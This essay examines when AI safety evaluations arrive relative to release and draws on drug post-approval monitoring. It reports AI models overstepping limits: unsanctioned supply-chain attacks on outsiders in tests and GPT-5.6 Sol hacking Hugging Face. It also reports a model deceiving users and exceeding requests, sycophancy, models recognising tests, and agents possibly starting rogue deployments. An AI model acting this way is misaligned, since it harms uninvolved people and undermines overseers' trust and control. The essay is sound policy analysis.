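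The method has limits even in ordinary chat. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also replays what people asked an older model, so it can miss what they will try with a more capable one.

Agents are harder to simulate because they search the web, edit files and run programs. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, the right version of the code and other records, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

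Outside evaluators can do a rougher version of this without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts still picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy could help an evaluator decide what to investigate, but it is too weak to justify blocking a release.

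### Earlier models as a baseline

A score is easier to interpret next to scores from models people already know. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with special access and relaxed filters. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that o3 behaved most robustly among OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with abuse. Anthropic's models were more cautious but often sycophantic. The exercise gave outsiders some safety results on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card.

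The filters were relaxed, so the results reflected the models more than the services customers used. They still showed which weaknesses to look for in the next models, and VentureBeat used them to advise companies on testing GPT-5. Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, which made the tests harder to repeat.

Old scores go out of date when the test changes. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns against comparing the card's results with those in earlier cards, because graders, data and policies have changed. The safest comparison is to rerun the old model alongside the new one, which is possible only while the old model is still available.

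Old tests can also become too easy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the company's short network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a more capable successor couldn't score higher. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), evaluators used a new, harder simulated network with no deliberately planted route for attackers. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on it for comparison.

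An incident with one model can become a test for the next. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). AISI then built simulations of such situations, in which a model gets a cybersecurity challenge and could attack uninvolved outsiders. The discovery came after Mythos 5's release in June, but AISI ran simulations of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

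AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) sets out the September finding that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors in these simulations. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the rate. AISI had switched off the filters that are meant to block such attacks, so customers would presumably see fewer.

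Test recognition could have raised this figure instead of lowering it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) concludes that Astra may have attacked in some cases because it thought the targets were simulated. AISI's Robert Kirk replied that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real. So a developer can't assume that correcting for test recognition will make a model look worse.

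By contrast, OpenAI's own comparison favoured Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Both results can be right, because a model has much less reason to attack anyone during ordinary coding than during a difficult cybersecurity challenge. But the coding result alone would have badly misled a company that planned to use Astra for security work.

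### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model also did more than users asked for without checking with them. According to Transformer's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was worse than its predecessors in both respects.

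OpenAI made this decision using results from before the release, so late results didn't cause it. But comparison with earlier models' scores showed that the new model had regressed, which could be hard to tell from its deception score alone. It is unclear how much the comparison affected the decision, because Jain's statement didn't include the scores or the limit.

A rule that each model must be at least as safe as the last would be too weak on its own. AISI published its finding on GPT-6 Astra on the day of the cancellation, so the predecessor was not a high standard. Small declines can also add up. If a developer accepts a 10% higher rate of misbehaviour seven times in a row, because each increase might be chance, the rate nearly doubles. Also comparing each model with a fixed, older version would reveal the trend.

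OpenAI intends to reuse the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so its findings on 6.1 should help it fix the problem. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that training a model to do better on the tests where the problem appeared may leave the underlying cause in place. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. A developer could get some of that evidence by setting aside half of the scenarios before starting the fix and using them only after finishing it.

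### The case against using public release as the reference point

All these comparisons count a result as early if it arrives before public release. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this cutoff is too late. Thieves could steal a model as soon as it exists, employees could misuse it in secret, and the model itself could pursue harmful goals during training or internal use. A test just before public release does little about these risks.

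The essay compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers need strong security long before anyone uses the result. Crash tests before sale are early enough for cars, because a car can't hit a pedestrian while it stays in the factory, but an AI agent with internet access can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face on their own initiative during one of OpenAI's internal tests, according to MacRumors (2026). Any result from that test came before the unreleased model's public release, but too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. It was not an isolated case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI alone documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

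Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He thinks a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or the developer's own tests.

OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face incident and before it released Astra. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Under the new rules, a model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use. The July findings therefore came early enough to change how OpenAI handled its next model.

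### Assessing companies on a schedule

If the danger starts before release, evaluators also need to assess models at other times. METR now proposes assessing AI companies at regular intervals, including the models they haven't released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first trial of this approach, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information on how the companies used and monitored AI agents.

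METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it hard to shut down. This conclusion covers four companies over one month, so no test of a single model at launch could support it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the approach much more promising for this kind of risk than testing single models at public release.

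A schedule doesn't remove delays, however. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR's second exercise covered August to October 2026. Between the two periods, Anthropic released Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and both July incidents took place. Four assessments a year would have left shorter gaps, but a developer could still train and use a new model between assessments. An extra assessment after a serious incident or a large jump in ability would cover some of these cases.

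The companies also kept considerable control. They couldn't block the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact confidential information. They could also withdraw without a public announcement until they had approved the use of that information. METR admits that its need to stay on good terms with them affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

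Companies can also write such assessments themselves and have an outsider check them. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its review on 8 May. The public could read both without waiting for a new model, but METR was again judging a situation more than two months old.

### What public release still changes

Public release still matters because many more people then use and attack the model, so a fault that seemed minor inside the company might be a serious public problem a week later. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. If 5,000 employees each have 40 conversations a day before release, it appears about once every five days. If 100 million people each have five a day afterward, it appears 500 times a day.

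The effect on attackers can be just as large. If each person who tries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past the safeguards, 100 testers together have about a 1% chance of finding one, while 50,000 outsiders have about a 99% chance. One success may be enough, since the finder can publish the method.

METR accepts much of this. In footnotes to its essay, it says that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime, and that developers should keep running them. Hobbhahn's claim is strongest for harm that a model can cause without any users, and much weaker for fraud, dangerous advice or help with weapons, where the harm depends on who has access.

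The deadline for a test depends on the danger. Before a developer first connects a model to the internet, even for a test, it needs to know whether the model attacks outsiders. Before the public can use the model, the developer needs to know how easily people get past the safeguards. Some faults are too rare for any test of practical size to find, and the developer will learn about them only from the public.

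## What drug safety shows about evaluation after approval

Drug trials involve a limited number of patients, so they can miss rare harms. Regulators therefore keep looking for harms and assessing them after approval, while doctors prescribe the drug. This work, called pharmacovigilance, has changed how doctors use many drugs, though often only years later. AI has only parts of such a system, but people could find a hosted model's rare faults much sooner than a drug's if somebody collected the reports.

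### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them gets liver failure. The drug may still cause it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 5% chance that all 3,000 patients avoided it (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: if a harm doesn't occur in n patients, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

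According to Fortune (2017), most trials for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases if a million people later took the drug. If a harm takes a year to develop, a six-month trial will miss it however many patients take part.

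Harms that also occur without the drug are harder to detect, because no single case stands out. Suppose 1% of patients normally have a heart attack in a year and a drug raises this to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, there would be about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Yet if a million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

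The same arithmetic applies to AI. A developer that sees no fault in 10,000 test conversations can rule out only fault rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million real conversations would contain 30,000 faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would go unseen in about nine out of ten such tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in 100 million real conversations. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need 3 million test conversations without a fault and a grader that almost never missed one.

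The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 conversations consist of 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the fault depends entirely on the prompt, the developer has really tested 100 cases and can only rule out rates above 3%. Drug trials can break the second assumption by leaving out old or very ill patients who will later take the drug.

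### From a report to a warning

Pharmacovigilance often starts with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator that someone fell ill after taking a drug. One report proves little, because some patients would have fallen ill anyway. Regulators therefore use signal detection, which means looking for a reaction that appears unusually often in the reports about one drug.

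A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Reports about | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the drug and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, so the ratio is 4. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression of neuroleptic malignant syndrome* says the European Medicines Agency uses this measure. The paper counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. The chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, is about 41 in the example, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 2.6 to 6.2.

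The ratio compares shares of reports, not risks to patients, so it doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. Publicity can distort it. If a news story led to 4,000 extra reports of headaches, the 20 liver cases would be only 0.4% of the drug's 5,000 reports. The ratio would drop to 0.8 and the signal would disappear, though just as many patients had liver failure.

To estimate the risk, investigators need to know how many people took the drug. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given the number of patients and the usual rate of the illness. It also suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, because doctors don't report them all. If 200,000 people took the drug for a year, and liver failure normally affects 5 in 100,000 people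 a year, there should be about 10 cases. Chance would produce 20 or more about 0.3% of the time. If a million people took the drug for a year, there should be about 50 cases, so 20 reports would look reassuring. But if doctors reported only a tenth of the cases, there were 200, four times the expected number.

Investigators can then compare the health records of people who took the drug with those of people who didn't. But the two groups may differ in other ways. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn of confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug also makes the harm more likely. For example, severe depression makes people more likely both to receive antidepressants and to consider suicide, so the drugs can appear to cause suicidal thoughts even if they don't.

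The same problem arises in evaluating AI. If people who use a chatbot for companionship have more mental health crises than other people, the chatbot may be causing harm, or people in distress may be more likely to use it that way.

If a drug appears to cause harm after approval, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* found that about a third of the alerts it studied led to a restriction and almost half to a change in the official product information. Only about 5% to 7% of the drugs with alerts were withdrawn.

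Reports can also show who is most at risk. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe how individual doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccinations. Researchers later analysed reports in VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines, and found that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. Officials can use this kind of finding to advise younger men specifically without discouraging everyone else.

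### How long the findings take

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 were safety communications, and 3 were withdrawals. Late findings therefore mostly changed how doctors used a drug without taking it off the market.

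Drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as other drugs. One possible explanation is that reviewers miss things when they are short of time, which would be a bad sign for AI evaluators with a week before launch. Another is that difficult cases take longer to review. Drugs that were approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, which fits the second explanation better.

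In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. To find out whether this helped, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, extended the count to 560 drugs approved up to 2019. The FDA had taken a safety action on 23% of them. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Across all the drugs, though, the time to the first action showed no statistically significant change, so the evidence that the new powers made the FDA faster is mixed.

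Withdrawals usually take longer than warnings. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched for the first published report of each harm and compared its date with that of the first withdrawal in any country. The median gap was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Finding a harm sooner didn't lead to quicker action on it. Countries also reached different decisions, with 179 of the drugs withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide.

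The evidence behind the withdrawals was often weak. In 71% of cases, the best available evidence was a collection of case reports, and regulators had a randomised trial or a systematic review in only 7%. Regulators were evidently willing to act without proof. But Onakpoya and colleagues studied only drugs that left the market, so we can't tell from their figures how many case reports were false alarms or how many harmful drugs stayed on sale.

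The painkiller rofecoxib is an example of slow action on an early warning. Merck launched it as Vioxx in 1999. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. Merck and the FDA added the finding to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That trial was testing whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps. If Merck had instead begun a large trial of the heart risk in 2000, doctors might have had a clear answer much earlier.

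### Studies that companies promise for later

Regulators often approve a drug expecting the company to answer remaining questions afterwards. According to The Rheumatologist, *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined 614 studies that the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, 54% were complete, 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started.

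The FDA disputed this account, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. The agency said the 20% included studies that companies had started and later ended, and studies it had excused them from. By its own count, 88% of required studies were on schedule. Both figures can be right, because a study can be on schedule and still unfinished. The FDA's figure better shows whether companies are keeping their promises, but a doctor who needs a study's results has to wait until it is finished.

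Woloshin and colleagues also knew of no case in which the FDA had fined a company for missing a deadline, although it had been able to do so for ten years. The agency said it preferred to give companies a chance to correct the problem first. Mezher found one warning letter on the subject since 2012.

More recent figures are better. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues examined 88 required or promised trials of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, and found that companies had completed 76 of them (86%), as reported by Al-Faruque (2026). But the companies published the results of only 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the trials of whether a drug worked, so patients and doctors could not use the results of a quarter of the completed safety trials.

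Accelerated approval is probably the nearest medical equivalent to releasing an AI model before its main tests are finished. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, on the condition that the company later confirms that patients benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 uses of cancer drugs approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had gained regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still pending.

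The median time to withdraw a use was 3.8 years if the confirming trial was already under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it wasn't. There were only 31 withdrawals and the times varied widely, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Still, an AI developer could follow the same principle by giving an outside evaluator access and agreeing on a publication date before launch.

A late result can be a warning. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines Granted Accelerated Approval by the FDA* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirming trials soonest, and advises patients and doctors to be cautious about drugs whose trials are late. Customers could be just as cautious when an AI evaluation result is missing. For example, if 20% of results are bad, and developers publish 80% of good results on time but only 40% of bad ones, a result that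 hasn't appeared by the deadline has a 43% chance of being bad.

A required study may meet its deadline and still come very late for patients. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* covers 26 cancer drugs that the EU approved under a similar scheme. The median deadline for a drug's last required study was almost four years after approval, and for nine of the drugs it was more than five years after.

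Regulators also find more harm when they require companies to look for it. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs and found that 36 had a later safety action, usually a new warning. These included 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirming studies had to include a safety analysis, and 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses mainly where it already had doubts. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that an AI model with many published faults is worse than one with few, since it may just have been tested more.

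### Where the comparison with AI fails

A warning after four years is still useful for a drug that doctors will prescribe for another ten. It would be useless for most leading AI models, which may have a successor after two months. But people use a popular model so often that reports of problems could build up much faster. The table compares an invented drug with an invented hosted model.

| | Drug | Hosted model |
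|---|---|---|
| Use | 50,000 patients a year | 100 million conversations a day |
| Rate of the harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Cases | 5 a year | 100 a day |
| Share that someone reports | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Reports | One every 2 years | One every 10 days |
| Average time to the third report | 6 years | 30 days |

The usual criteria require at least three reports for a signal. Users of the model file that many in a month, even though its fault is a hundred times rarer and they report it a hundred times less often. A developer with a monitor that recognised the fault in its own records could find it on the first day.

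This works only if the reports are about the same model. A tablet of rofecoxib from 2004 contained the same substance as one from 1999, but a developer can change a hosted model without changing its name. Suppose 10 of 5,000 reports about a model mention it encouraging self-harm. That is 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for other models, so there is no signal. But if all 10 are among the 500 reports since the last update, the share for the new version is 2%, four times the share for other models. Each report should therefore include the date and, if possible, identify the exact snapshot.

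AI misuse also differs from drug side effects because people who attack AI models adapt to warnings. Someone who has got a model to write working malware has no reason to report it, so voluntary reports will reveal harm to users much better than harm that users do to others. To find harm to others, developers have to search their own records, or investigators have to start from the victims. A regulator can normally tell everyone about a drug's side effect at once. But Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that information about AI incidents and misuse could help malicious people, and that governments would need to coordinate how they share it.

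Outsiders also lack reliable counts of how much people use each AI model. Drug investigators can estimate exposure from sales and prescriptions, but the developer or host of an AI model usually has the usage numbers and keeps them private. Suppose a public register received 50 reports of dangerous medical advice from one model and 10 from another. The first would look worse, but if the first had answered 20 times as many medical questions, the second's rate of reports would be four times as high.

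Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how much their models are used, in total and by sector, region and purpose. They accept that some of this information is commercially sensitive. Such requests would work less well for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own machines, where nobody can count the conversations.

AI developers can find out what caused a harm more easily than drug companies can. They can give randomly chosen users the old or the new version and compare the two groups, which avoids confounding by indication. They can also run the old version on a conversation that went wrong to see how it would have answered, while a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient without the drug.

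Drugs and AI models differ even more in how problems are fixed after release. A new warning on a drug label works only if doctors read it and change what they prescribe, while a patch to a hosted model reaches every user. A late finding about a hosted model can therefore prevent a larger share of the remaining harm than one about a drug. A late finding about an open-weight model can prevent less, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using it indefinitely, whereas patients run out of a withdrawn drug once pharmacies stop selling it.

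The drug record also supports CNAS's proposal for graded responses to a bypass. Only 3 of the 123 safety events Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 ended all access at once.

Most AI models are released on the developer's decision, without a regulator's approval, which counts against relying on late results. Doctors can accept some uncertainty about a new drug partly because a regulator has already reviewed its trials and decided that the benefits justify the risks. If governments copied only the monitoring that follows drug approval, it would have to catch common faults in AI models as well as rare ones, and users would suffer the common ones first.

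### Reporting systems for AI

Dai and colleagues propose a version of drug safety reporting for AI. People affected by a system would report specific experiences, the organisation running the scheme would look for patterns, and certain patterns would trigger action. As far as they know, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they can't show how often one model fails. Programmes that pay people for finding faults usually deal with each fault separately.

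Dai and colleagues argue that social media stood in for a formal reporting system when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many users had the same complaint, and the fault was easy to illustrate with funny or alarming screenshots. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged spiritual delusions. These cases had developed over weeks, so OpenAI couldn't fix the problem just by restoring an older version. Dai and colleagues suspect that the stories also had less effect because they looked like separate personal tragedies, though a formal system could have counted them.

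Even informal posts can contain an early signal. Other researchers, cited by Dai and colleagues, found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone following these posts could have noticed the increase almost as it happened. But they couldn't have told from the posts how common such use was, or whether GPT-4o had caused the increase.

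The usefulness of a reporting system depends largely on who runs it. A developer can check a report against its records and repair the model, but it can also ignore an embarrassing pattern. An outside body can't repair the model and may know only what the reports contain, though it can apply pressure through the press or the courts. A large customer falls between the two. For instance, Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes. The hospital can report patterns of errors to the supplier and warn its own staff in the meantime.

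Governments have so far done more to plan systems for reporting harm from AI than to collect reports. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended such a system in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They pointed out that existing regulators could, without new powers over AI, deal with some of the problems it uncovered. For example, a medical regulator might already be able to act on a pattern of errors in a diagnostic tool.

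*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe how undeveloped the field is. Workshop participants agreed that AI systems need monitoring after release, but they had no settled methods or common vocabulary, and companies shared too little information about incidents. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor incidents.

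NIST has begun to respond. *AI Incident Management*, which Raunak and Cihon presented at a workshop in May 2026, describes a federal plan to include AI in existing incident response procedures. NIST has since announced key practices for incident readiness and response. Judging by their title, they cover the training and evaluation of very advanced AI, so they may do little about problems the public discovers in use.

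California's SB 53 already requires the developer of a model above the law's size threshold to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports.

However, the definition is narrow, covering events such as deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model. The GPT-4o update would almost certainly not have qualified. American drug companies also have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction, but one patient's hospital stay can count as serious. The FDA therefore gets enough reports to look for patterns, while California may get only a handful a year. Those few could still be useful for investigating individual disasters.

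The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm than California's. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the harms it covers include serious damage to mental health. A developer that learned of a severe delusion linked to its chatbot might therefore have to report it in Europe but not in California.

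Stein and colleagues also point to Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents. Both articles concern high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, and the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems.

It is too early to say how well these laws work. California exempts individual reports from public-records requests, and its first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The European reports go to officials, and the code doesn't require anyone to publish the totals. If both governments published the number of reports for each model and how much people used it, outsiders could at least compare reporting rates. They would also need to know what the developer did about each report and how long that took, since the history of drug withdrawals suggests that finding a harm sooner doesn't guarantee faster action.
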